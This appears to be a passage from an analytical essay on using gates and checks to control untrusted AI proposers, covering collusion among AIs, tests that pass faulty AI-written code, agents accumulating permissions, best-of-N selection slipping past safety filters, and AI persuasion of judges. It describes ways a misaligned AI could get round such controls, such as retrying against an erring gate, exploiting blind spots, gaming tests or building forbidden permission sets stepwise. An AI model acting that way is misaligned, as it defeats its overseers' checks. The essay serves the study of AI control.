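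If both AIs added 0.2 for any drug, whoever made it, ε would be 0.1 and the guarantee would allow a loss of 0.2. The doctor would have the same guarantee with only one of these AIs, and adding a hundred more with the same bias would not improve it. The condition therefore accounts for shared bias, which makes ε larger, but an owner can't use the condition to find out how large ε is. To do that, the owner would have to know the AIs' aims, and its own, well enough to compare them.

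Collina and colleagues give one reason to expect a small ε. If each AI's score equals the user's on average, with independent random errors, the errors tend to cancel out. Their formula for how many AIs are enough is

*k* > ln(2 × actions × states / δ) / (2ε²),

where "states" is the number of possible sets of facts and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With ten actions, ten states, a 5% chance of failure and an ε of 0.1, this comes to 415 AIs. Fewer may be enough, since the formula is cautious, but only a handful of companies train leading models, and they use much of the same text. Their errors are unlikely to be independent.

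In the MovieLens experiment, the simple average of the AIs did worse than the best single AI, so their errors did not just cancel out. The improvement came from using the human ratings to choose weights. The ETHICS test could not have detected a bias shared by all the AIs, because the same model supplied both their answers and the target.

AIs might also coordinate, since a Nash equilibrium rules out only changes that one AI would make alone. But the proof requires only that each AI scores at least as much as it would if the user had an aligned adviser, so the user loses at most 2ε under any agreement that meets this condition. An agreement that harms the user more would leave at least one AI worse off than it would be with an aligned adviser. Suppose that half of the patients need each drug, and that the two drug companies' AIs agreed to recommend each drug half of the time, regardless of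 the patient. Each AI would average 0.6. With an aligned adviser it would average 0.7, because both AIs also value the patient's health, so neither has a reason to agree.

AIs can still make harmful agreements if one accepts a lower score in return for something the scores leave out, such as a favour in a later decision or protection from a threat. Copies of one model may not need an agreement. If they all want the same proposal approved, then, like the two prosecutors, none of them gains by revealing what the others hide.

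## Does the gate test what its owner cares about?

With the Riemann hypothesis, it hardly mattered which valid proof the AI submitted, but few other gates are like that. The *spread* of the accepted set *A*, written *D*, is the difference in the owner's score *v* between its best and worst members. A proposer's choice within *A* is harmless when *D* is zero and can be very harmful when *D* is large.

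Rafy's grid checker limits how much supply a command may cut off, but not whose. If the limit is two megawatts, a command that cuts off two megawatts passes whether the supply was going to an industrial estate or a hospital. The grid company could add a rule about hospitals, and another about people who use breathing machines at home. Each rule removes bad proposals from *A*, but only after somebody has thought of the rule.

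The people the gate is meant to protect may also disagree. Residents of two districts will rank a power cut in one of them differently, so there may be no single *v* to write into the test. Ammann's version of Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA treats this as an open problem. Specifications contain choices about acceptable risk and whose preferences to favour, and the programme is looking for ways to make those choices legitimate to the people they affect.

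### Guarantees about a model

According to Ammann, once AI can supply the proofs, trust moves into the specifications and assumptions. Critics doubt that the specifications and assumptions deserve that trust. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* collects and answers their objections. "Guaranteed Safe AI" refers to designs, like Dalrymple's original gatekeeper, that rely on proofs about a mathematical model of the world.

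Many of the objections come from Andrew Dickson, who argues that such proofs concern only a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. Even a good model needs accurate data about the starting conditions, which may be impossible to collect. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers could guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Somebody must still show that the model matches the world, so the scheme hasn't solved the problem and "you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

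The advocates reply that a model can be reliable without being exact. It has to be a *sound over-approximation*, which means that it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for some things that could not. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Rafy's grid checker released unsafe commands when the lines could carry 20% less than it assumed. A checker that allowed for each line's capacity being anywhere from 75% to 100% of the assumed figure would have blocked every command that overloaded a line, along with some safe ones.

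*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a guarantee can be a limit on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats. A monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious controller when the two differ. Operators can also approve an AI for a short period and check it again before renewing approval. The paper says that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least states them openly so that people can examine them.

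These replies address the complaint that models are inexact, but they help less when the owner's specification leaves something out. A conservative model removes from *A* the proposals that would fail the test in reality, but it keeps those that would pass and still disappoint the owner. And if nobody understands a system well, a model that allowed for everything the system might do could be so broad that the gate would reject every proposal. The advocates accept that reasonable people disagree about how much AI can help people model complicated systems, and how soon.

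Omohundro points out that engineers already have design rules for many known hazards and often fail to follow them. Formal versions of the rules, applied to detailed digital copies of real systems, could guarantee that engineers followed them. That would be an improvement, but engineers wrote the rules for colleagues who also wanted their aeroplanes to be safe. Nobody knows how well the rules would work against a designer trying to produce an aeroplane that obeyed every rule and still crashed.

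### Following the rules and doing what the user wanted

Computer security has a well-developed version of this distinction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* separates "authorization security" from "overall safety". It describes a gate in which a language model can only choose from a fixed list of action types, and an ordinary program allows or denies each request according to who is asking, what the task is and how sensitive the data are. If that program is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action.

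If a user has permission to send emails, the gate will let the AI send them, even harmful ones. The owner could add rules about recipients and attachments, but the harm may be in what the message means.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that gates for AI agents confuse whether an action would follow the rules with whether it is what the user wanted. The first question has a yes-or-no answer that somebody can confirm later, for example by checking that a payment stayed under its limit. The second has no such answer because intent has no formal definition, and Bhatia and Neuman think nobody can settle it even afterwards, since the user's state of mind can't be observed and later feedback mainly shows what the user was willing to put up with.

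Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, an open standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026 for purchases by AI agents. The standard uses cryptography to tie a purchase to the amount, merchant and time window that a person authorised. It also carries the person's open-ended instructions, but Mastercard and Google don't claim that it enforces them. Bhatia and Neuman think the engineering is sound but worry that the name will make auditors and users think somebody has verified the instructions too. They propose that every gate report a pass or fail on the rules and, separately, an estimate of how well the action fits the user's intent.

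A gate that acts on such an estimate needs a cut-off. One that is too low lets unwanted actions through, while one that is too high makes the system ask for confirmation so often that users learn to approve without reading. Bhatia and Neuman suggest setting the cut-off mainly by how hard the action would be to reverse. They admit that nobody can calibrate it properly, because the only available data are the same unreliable feedback.

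Their claim seems too strong for simple errands. Someone who asked for a train ticket to Leeds and received one to Lincoln knows that something went wrong. The claim is more convincing for open-ended tasks, where people often discover what they want by seeing what they get. But an owner who can score finished work, even roughly, can estimate *D* without defining intent, because the scores show how much the accepted proposals differ.

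### Code that passes its tests

Some of the best evidence comes from software, which has both mechanical gates and owners who can say what they think of the results. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, an AI changes a project's code and a program runs tests on the result. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the main version, may want more than the tests cover.

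In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The changes addressed 95 problems and came from five models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them which changes were AI-written.

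The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which the same projects had once approved. Owners' judgements are clearly noisy, so METR scaled the AI results to allow for this. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its scaled score was 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests (35 points without it), and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

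Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem, and others broke something else. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Breaking other code is more serious because it can harm everyone who relies on the project, while a clumsy fix gives a maintainer some tidying to do.

Tests that accept bad work can also reject good work, though these tests seldom did. METR showed the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had rejected valid work for only one problem. That error may be more common elsewhere. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem.

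METR warns against reading its result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might also remove many of the faults. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

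*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that used later models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. It examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each solution, an AI agent split the task description into separate requirements, looked for any that the solution might break, and wrote new tests for them. A failed test counted against the solution only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it and a second AI agent agreed that the task description called for the tested behaviour.

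In one task, the official test checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another. A model's program passed by cutting bytes off the end of its file, which was then no longer in a valid compressed format.

| Benchmark | Source of the original tests | Solutions that passed them | Share that broke a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | the projects' developers | 805 | 7.6% |
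| SkillsBench | the benchmark's contributors | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | the projects' developers, with human review | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | the benchmark's authors | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | the benchmark's experts | 28 | 53.6% |

Overall, 34.4% of the solutions broke at least one requirement. Nearly two-thirds of the solutions came from DeepSWE, so this rate mostly reflects that benchmark, whose tests were written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of older ones.

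The exact share is uncertain because AI agents did all the judging. As a shortcut, Yao and colleagues also ran each new test on every solution to the same task. This rejected 64% of the solutions on three of the benchmarks, but only about half of those rejections matched the results of the full audit. They attribute the disagreement mainly to task descriptions that were vague about what a solution had to do.

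Their most important finding for a fixed gate is that adding tests in advance helped little. On the same three benchmarks, they used AI to strengthen the tests before it had seen any solutions. One method caught about 10% of the faulty solutions that the full audit found, and another about 13%. The full audit did better because it examined what each solution did. It also had a correct solution for comparison, which an owner who wants an AI to do something new will not have.

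On SWE-bench Verified, Yao and colleagues rejected 7.6% of the passing solutions, while METR's maintainers rejected roughly half. The two figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and samples. But Yao and colleagues checked only whether solutions violated the task description's requirements, whereas maintainers could object to anything. Much of what maintainers care about probably isn't in the description.

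Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, has tried to write down more of what maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their own standards into criteria. One task asked for a single function that would print every warning in a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The program's output was correct, but it could go wrong if somebody later changed where the function sent its text, a risk that no test of the program's present behaviour could have detected.

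Under these criteria, where failing any essential one meant a score of zero, Opus 4.8 came first in June 2026 with 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since published a second version of the benchmark. Lu and colleagues could not reduce code quality to a mechanical test, so they had a language model judge each change against written criteria. This brings the gate closer to testing what the maintainers want, but that part of the gate is now a fallible judge, which a proposer might influence through its comments or the way it presents its code.

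### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

An owner may accept either of two proposals but not want both. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider agents that obtain resources such as login credentials, rented computers and the services of other agents. Suppose an owner would let an agent read sensitive files or publish material externally, but not both, because an agent with both permissions could leak the files. A gate that judges each permission separately will grant both. Even a single gatekeeper with perfectly consistent standards can make this mistake, whereas the majority cycles described earlier need a group of voters.

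Zhu and Wang's solution is a gate that keeps track of *H*, everything the agent and its helpers already hold. The gate accepts a new item *x* only if the owner's policy permits the whole collection *H* ∪ {*x*}. The policy must also permit every subset of a permitted collection, so an agent can never break a rule by giving something up.

Such a gate can enforce limits that no test of single items could. For example, an agent allowed one helper might sign up four free ones under different names, and a gate that tracked only spending would miss this. It would also miss an agent that bought a credential, got a refund and kept the credential. Zhu and Wang's gate also checks what arrives, because a supplier could fill a proper order for a cheap read-only computer with one that has administrator powers. In their tests, the gate accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe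 ones. They had specified these cases in advance, so the result shows that the program applies its policy correctly but doesn't show that the policy covers everything an owner would object to.

Zhu and Wang's safety proofs assume that every acquisition goes through the gate, that the gate can detect when two names belong to the same party, and that the policy is correct. A correct policy becomes harder to write as the number of items grows. Thirty permitted items form 435 pairs and more than a billion possible collections, so an owner has to rely on general rules and hope they exclude every bad combination. No algorithm can determine, for every possible system of permissions, whether a right could eventually reach someone who should not have it. Zhu and Wang avoid this problem by covering only resource types that somebody has described to the gate in advance, and by refusing anything for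 which the evidence is missing or unclear.

A gate that checks only an agent's current permissions can also fail to prevent a leak. The agent could read sensitive files, give up its permission to read them, and then ask for permission to publish, which the gate would grant. To prevent this, the gate would need a record of past permissions and would have to treat the agent as if it had kept a copy of everything it read.

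The proposer keeps some influence even if the gate has a perfect memory. If an agent may have either of two permissions but not both, whichever it requests first rules out the other unless the owner steps in. The spread *D* should therefore cover the collections of permissions an agent can build up, as well as single proposals.

A gate can also do harm by stopping a sequence of actions halfway. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, a user lets an AI assistant pay a deposit on a rented flat and send the necessary documents. The assistant pays the deposit, and then the letting agency's AI demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. The gate correctly blocks the transfer of this data, so the application fails and the user loses the deposit. Every decision followed the rules, but the user would have been better off if the assistant had done nothing.

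The first approval made the status quo worse. A human gatekeeper who weighed the agency's demand against the loss of the deposit might well have given in, for the same reason that voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model accept a larger budget when the alternative is a closed school. A gate with a memory could withhold approval of the deposit until there was a plan for what to do if a later step failed. Bhatia and Neuman similarly propose that the permission itself specify the action that will limit the damage. They suspect that developers would take less care over the initial checks if recovery became too easy.

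### Measuring the spread

In any particular field, people can check whether a gate tests the right things by measuring how much the accepted proposals differ in value to the owner. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) comes close to doing this for AI-written changes meant to make software run faster. It examined 30 changes that projects had already merged. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. The tests that accompanied the changes were little help in telling these apart, because in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old code. Measuring speed avoids the noise in maintainers' opinions, though speed is only part of what a maintainer wants.

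These software studies used proposals from ordinary models that were asked to do a good job. None of them searched for the worst proposal that a gate would accept, so the true spread could be much larger than the one they observed. The battery experiments by Zhou and colleagues were more informative on this point, because they included an attacker trained to look for expensive schedules that the gate would pass.

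A random sample cannot replace that kind of search. Suppose an owner examines 300 randomly chosen accepted proposals and finds none harmful. The owner can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such proposals are harmful, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But a hostile proposer doesn't choose at random, and it needs only one harmful proposal that the gate will accept. A small measured spread is therefore convincing only if someone skilled at finding bad proposals has tried to make it large.

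## Does more capability buy more influence?

A wide spread in the accepted set hurts the owner only if the proposer can find the bad end of it, which takes skill. So one can test the outcome claim directly by holding the gate fixed, making the proposer better at searching, and measuring how the owner fares.

### A fixed bar and a growing search

Suppose each candidate proposal is worth *x* to the owner, with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gate measures *x* exactly and accepts anything worth at least 0.5. A rejection leaves the owner with 0. The proposer draws *n* candidates at random and submits one that will pass, if it has one.

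A hostile proposer submits the candidate with the lowest *x* that passes. With a single candidate it has no choice to make. The candidate passes half of the time and is then worth 0.75 on average, so the owner expects 0.375. If *k* candidates pass, the lowest of them averages 0.5 + 0.5/(*k* + 1), which is 0.75 for one, 0.67 for two and 0.6 for four. Weighting these values by the probability of each *k* gives the owner an expected value of

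0.5 − (1/2)ⁿ + (1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹) / (*n* + 1).

The table compares this proposer with one whose taste has nothing to do with *x* and one that shares the owner's aims.

| Candidates | Chance that one passes | Owner's value, hostile proposer | Owner's value, unrelated taste | Owner's value, shared aims | Gap between hostile and shared aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
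| 2 | 75% | 0.542 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.633 | 0.727 | 0.820 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.590 | 0.749 | 0.909 | 0.32 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.510 | 0.750 | 0.990 | 0.48 |

As a hostile proposer becomes more skilled, the owner benefits at first, because a mediocre find is better for the owner than none. The owner's value peaks at five candidates. After that, something nearly always passes, and extra candidates mostly give the proposer a wider choice of poor ones. When the proposer's taste is unrelated to the owner's, the owner's value rises towards 0.75 and stays there. The outcome claim fails in every column, but the bound claim holds in every row because the gate never approves anything worth less than 0.5.

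The last column measures influence, which grows throughout, even between one candidate and five, where the owner's results also improve as the hostile proposer gets better. An owner who judged the proposer by whether results were improving would see nothing wrong until those results had passed their peak. The gap cannot exceed 0.5, the spread of the accepted set, but it reaches almost two-thirds of that limit with ten candidates.

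As with the rule from Kleinberg and Kleinberg, an owner who knows *n* can avoid the losses after the peak by raising the bar as *n* grows. For ten candidates, the best bar is 0.77 and the owner averages 0.78. For a hundred, both figures are about 0.95.

### Repeated tries against a gate that errs

The gate in that example never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that a gate wrongly passes 1% of bad proposals, and that each mistake is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* bad proposals gets through is

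1 − 0.99ᴺ,

which is 63% for 100 tries and 95% for 300. Making the gate ten times as accurate only raises the number of tries needed by a factor of ten, to about 3,000 for a 95% chance. That may not be many for an AI.

Limiting the number of tries helps more. A proposer with ten tries succeeds less than 10% of the time. But the limit has to cover every try, including any the proposer makes privately on a copy of the gate.

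The number of failures is also evidence about the proposal that finally passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning in language models, gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong as

(1 − α)ε / ρ,

where α is the share of the model's answers that are right, ε is the share of wrong answers that pass, and ρ is the share of all answers that pass. Let ε be 1%, and suppose that every right answer passes. If a model is right half of the time, about 1% of its accepted answers are wrong. If it is right once in a hundred tries, about half of them are. An owner should therefore look harder at a proposal that passed after 99 rejections than at one that passed first time.

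Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this effect to work out how many attempts a model should make. Their models wrote short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and a larger hidden set then checked whether it was correct. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong one that had passed the basic tests lost four. For all four models in this analysis, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. The models solved the easy problems quickly, and on the hard ones that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

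Real gates rarely make independent mistakes. Suppose the gate passes 1% of bad proposals on average, but passes all of them on one task in a hundred and none on the others. Making a hundred tries at the same task then has the same 1% chance of success as making one. But a proposer that discovers such a blind spot can exploit it repeatedly. All of a deterministic checker's errors can be reused in this way.

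Correlated errors also make a second opinion less useful. If two gates made independent errors and each wrongly approved 1% of bad proposals, both would approve the same bad proposal once in 10,000 tries. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, so extra judges are useful where their mistakes differ.

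The gatekeeper's error rate may also rise as proposers improve. Iyengar compared 17 models on one set of problems, using the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. The stronger model's mistakes were probably subtler. None of these models was trying to get wrong programs past the tests, so the figures don't measure how often a hostile model would succeed.

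Stroebl and colleagues had reported the apparent opposite, that accepted programs are more likely to be wrong when they come from weaker models. The two findings can both be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With the pass rates above, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. An owner whose AI is trying to help should generally prefer the stronger model, but should not assume that a gate tested on weak models will catch the same share of a strong model's errors.

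Gates that give a score are easier to adjust than pass-or-fail tests because they have a pass mark that can be reset. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score answers by their estimated quality. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of them passed more of the wrong answers from a large model than from a smaller one of the same family. When Iyengar reset the pass mark separately for each answering model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed more of the large model's wrong answers.

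### Choosing among the proposals that pass

The harm from a gate's errors also depends on how the proposer chooses among the candidates that pass. Suppose that half of all candidates are good, and that the gate passes 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 450 good and 5 bad ones pass. If the proposer picks at random from those that pass, it picks a bad one about 1% of the time, however many candidates there are. But a proposer that prefers bad candidates needs only one of them to pass, which happens 39% of the time with 100 candidates and 95% of the time with 600.

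An AI system can behave like the second proposer without any hostile intent. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a common arrangement in which a model writes *N* responses, a safety filter removes some, and a ranking model picks the highest-scoring one remaining. They prove that if unsafe responses that pass the filter are more likely than safe ones to get extremely high scores, the system will almost certainly pick an unsafe response once *N* is large enough, however rarely the filter errs. In a simulation where 39% of responses were safe and passed the filter, and 1% were unsafe and passed, the share of unsafe picks rose from 2% with one response to 99.96% with 8,192.

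The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used a separate classifier to judge which accepted responses were unsafe. With one response per request, 9.1% of the accepted responses were unsafe. With 256 to rank, that share rose to 13.4% under one ranking model but fell to 6.8% under another.

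This experiment comes close to measuring influence as defined earlier, because only the ranking changed while the candidates and the filter stayed the same. The choice of ranking model made no difference with one response, but made a difference of 6.6 percentage points with 256. Nearly all of that difference came from cases in which both safe and unsafe responses had passed the filter and the ranking determined which was chosen.

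More search against an imperfect gate doesn't necessarily make the results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns as a system selects more strongly for an imperfect score: true quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output, which does no harm because it still ranks the outputs correctly. The damage comes from errors that favour the kind of output the system is selecting for.

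Designers can limit that damage by selecting less aggressively. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes outputs unlike those the scoring model knows, and reports that quality then keeps improving as *N* grows. Wachi and colleagues limit how far the final choice can depart from a random pick among the accepted responses. This reduced the worse ranking model's influence, but with the better model it raised the share of unsafe picks from 6.8% to 8.7%. Both methods require control over how the system chooses among its outputs, but the owner of an untrusted proposer usually controls only the gate.

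### Where extra skill stops paying

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's trial, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the conviction threshold is 50%. Suppose the prosecutor starts with no tests and gradually acquires them. Every test identifies all the guilty, but some also return "guilty" for a share of the innocent.

| Most useful test available to the prosecutor | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
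| None | 0 | 70 |
| Never wrong | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong for 1 innocent defendant in 7 | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong for 2 in 7 | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong for 3 in 7 | 60 | 70 |
| Any further tests | 60 | 70 |

Giving the prosecutor more tests to choose from doubles the convictions from 30 to 60. Further skill adds none, because a test that cleared even fewer innocent people would lead to no convictions. The judge's results, like the owner's with the hostile proposer, improve when the prosecutor gets her first test and get worse as she gains more freedom to choose.

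More skill could get a prosecutor past this ceiling of 60 if the prosecutor could also change the judge's prior by framing the case differently, or persuade the judge to accept weaker evidence.

More skill can also stop helping a well-meaning proposer if the gatekeeper can't recognise good work. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew many answers to each problem from a language model. The chance that at least one was right eventually passed 95%, but three common ways of picking an answer stopped improving at about 100 answers per problem. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar shows that majority voting stayed near 43% accuracy while the share of problems with at least one right answer reached 98%.

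### Whether stronger models are more persuasive

Theory doesn't imply such a ceiling when the judge is fallible, so the effect of skill has to be tested by experiment. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one language model try to persuade another to support a claim, using 475 cases drawn mostly from online debates. The listener gave its position on a seven-point scale, from strong opposition to strong support. The table shows the average movement towards support.

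| Persuader | Listener | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.34 |

The strongest models of early 2025 persuaded the most in Cheng and You's tests. They conclude that persuasive ability improves with size, but size alone explains little, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did hardly better than the 8-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning against the Llama listener raised a 3-billion-parameter model's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38. The model also did better against Mistral-7B, which it had not trained against.

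When there was only one message, the listener mattered more than the persuader. Replacing the weakest persuader with the strongest added about 0.2 points against Llama, while replacing Llama with Mistral as the listener added 1.25. Even the untrained 3-billion-parameter model moved Mistral five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. On average, a rational judge's beliefs would not shift in the persuader's favour, so gains this large suggest that Mistral was a poor judge. An owner who wants to limit an AI's persuasive influence may therefore gain more from improving the gatekeeper than from weakening the proposer.

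Larger models also persuade people more, but only modestly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. This pattern was clearest among models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way. Among models used as their developers released them, the estimated increase was only 0.3 points, and the data were also consistent with no increase.

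Other kinds of capability mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points because of later training. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points over just telling it to be persuasive, while giving it personal information about the listener added less than half a point. For open-source models, generating at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one a scoring model predicted would persuade most also added 2.3 points. That method made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An owner can't safely judge how persuasive a proposer is by its size, because a small model with many tries may match a large one.

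In the same experiments, greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. The more persuasive GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

Newer models have become more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further. After 43 of the debaters had trained against the AI that beat them, it led by 4.1 points.

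The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent at human speed. Its usual messages were more than five times as long and arrived almost instantly. The limit cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The limited AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points, so a similar rule on the length and pace of a proposer's explanations would probably reduce its influence without removing it. However, these listeners were giving their political opinions and had no proposal to approve. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, but that would not help a gatekeeper who had already approved a proposal.

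### When a capable, misaligned proposer is still worth having

More influence for the AI doesn't always leave the owner worse off. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that whether an owner should let an agent with different aims decide for them depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its aims are to the owner's, and its *reach*, meaning which choices it can access.

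In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal odds, or leave it shut and get 0. She averages 2 by always opening it. Bob learns one value that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her aims and decided for her, she would average 2.33. But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal odds, so he sometimes opens it when she would want it shut, or leaves it shut when she would want it open. Alice then averages 1.92, slightly less than she would get without him, because she loses more from his different aims than she gains from his knowledge.

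Access to more gambles can reverse this result. In another example, Alice has access to three gambles that pay 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. Bob has the same three and two more, which pay 2.5 and 5. Both decline any gamble with a negative average. If each faces one of their available gambles at random, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob averages 1.9. Alice would gain from letting Bob choose for her even if he kept up to 1.23 each time.

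Herrmann and colleagues also prove that these bargains don't extend to every decision. Under their assumptions, if Alice would rather have Bob decide every problem, then whenever she preferred one action to another after learning his beliefs and aims, he would have to prefer it too. Unlimited delegation therefore requires near-perfect alignment, but an owner can accept much less alignment when delegating a limited set of decisions.

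A gate is one way to limit the set. In the example with the bar at 0.5, a hostile proposer with a hundred candidates gives the owner 0.51 on average, while a perfectly aligned one with a single candidate gives 0.375, so the owner should choose the hostile one. An aligned proposer with two candidates is better than either, at 0.583. The comparison also depends on what the owner gets after a rejection. If that were 0.55 instead of 0, the hostile proposer with a hundred candidates would leave the owner worse off on average, and the owner would have to raise the bar to at least 0.55 or stop using that proposer.

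## How real gatekeepers behave

People or other AI models make most decisions about AI proposals. Both can make errors when applying a fixed test or reasoning from evidence, but not all of these errors favour the proposer. Economists have measured some of them in laboratory games, where the experimenter knows the truth, sets both sides' aims and can calculate what rational players would do.

### The prosecutor's trial as a game

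In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested several theories of persuasion with one simple game. In the 2019 version of the paper, 384 undergraduates at New York University each played 25 rounds as either a sender or a receiver. A computer drew a ball from an urn holding two blue balls and one red. The receiver guessed the colour and won $2 for being right. The sender won $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

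Before seeing the ball, the sender publicly chose a reporting rule, such as always saying "red" when the ball was red and saying it half the time when the ball was blue. In some sessions this rule was binding. In others the sender could secretly revise it after seeing the ball, and the computer used the announced rule instead of the revised one either 80% or 20% of the time. The sender could lie in half the treatments and could send only the truth or a blank message in the rest.

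With a binding rule, the game is the prosecutor's trial with slightly different numbers. The sender should say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, so that a rational receiver guesses red two-thirds of the time. If lying is impossible, the sender can get the same result by sending a blank message for those balls instead. The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and a rational receiver's guess, where 1 means the receiver always learns the colour and 0 means the messages are useless.

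| How often the announced rule applied | Lying possible: theory | Lying possible: observed | Lying impossible: theory | Lying impossible: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As theory predicts, senders who were bound more tightly to their rules gave more information when they could lie and less when they couldn't. But senders with binding rules often failed to exploit them. Some lost money by behaving as if nothing bound them, which Fréchette and colleagues call "commitment blindness". These senders called every ball red when they could lie, which should convince nobody, and disclosed every red ball when they couldn't, which gave the receiver the truth.

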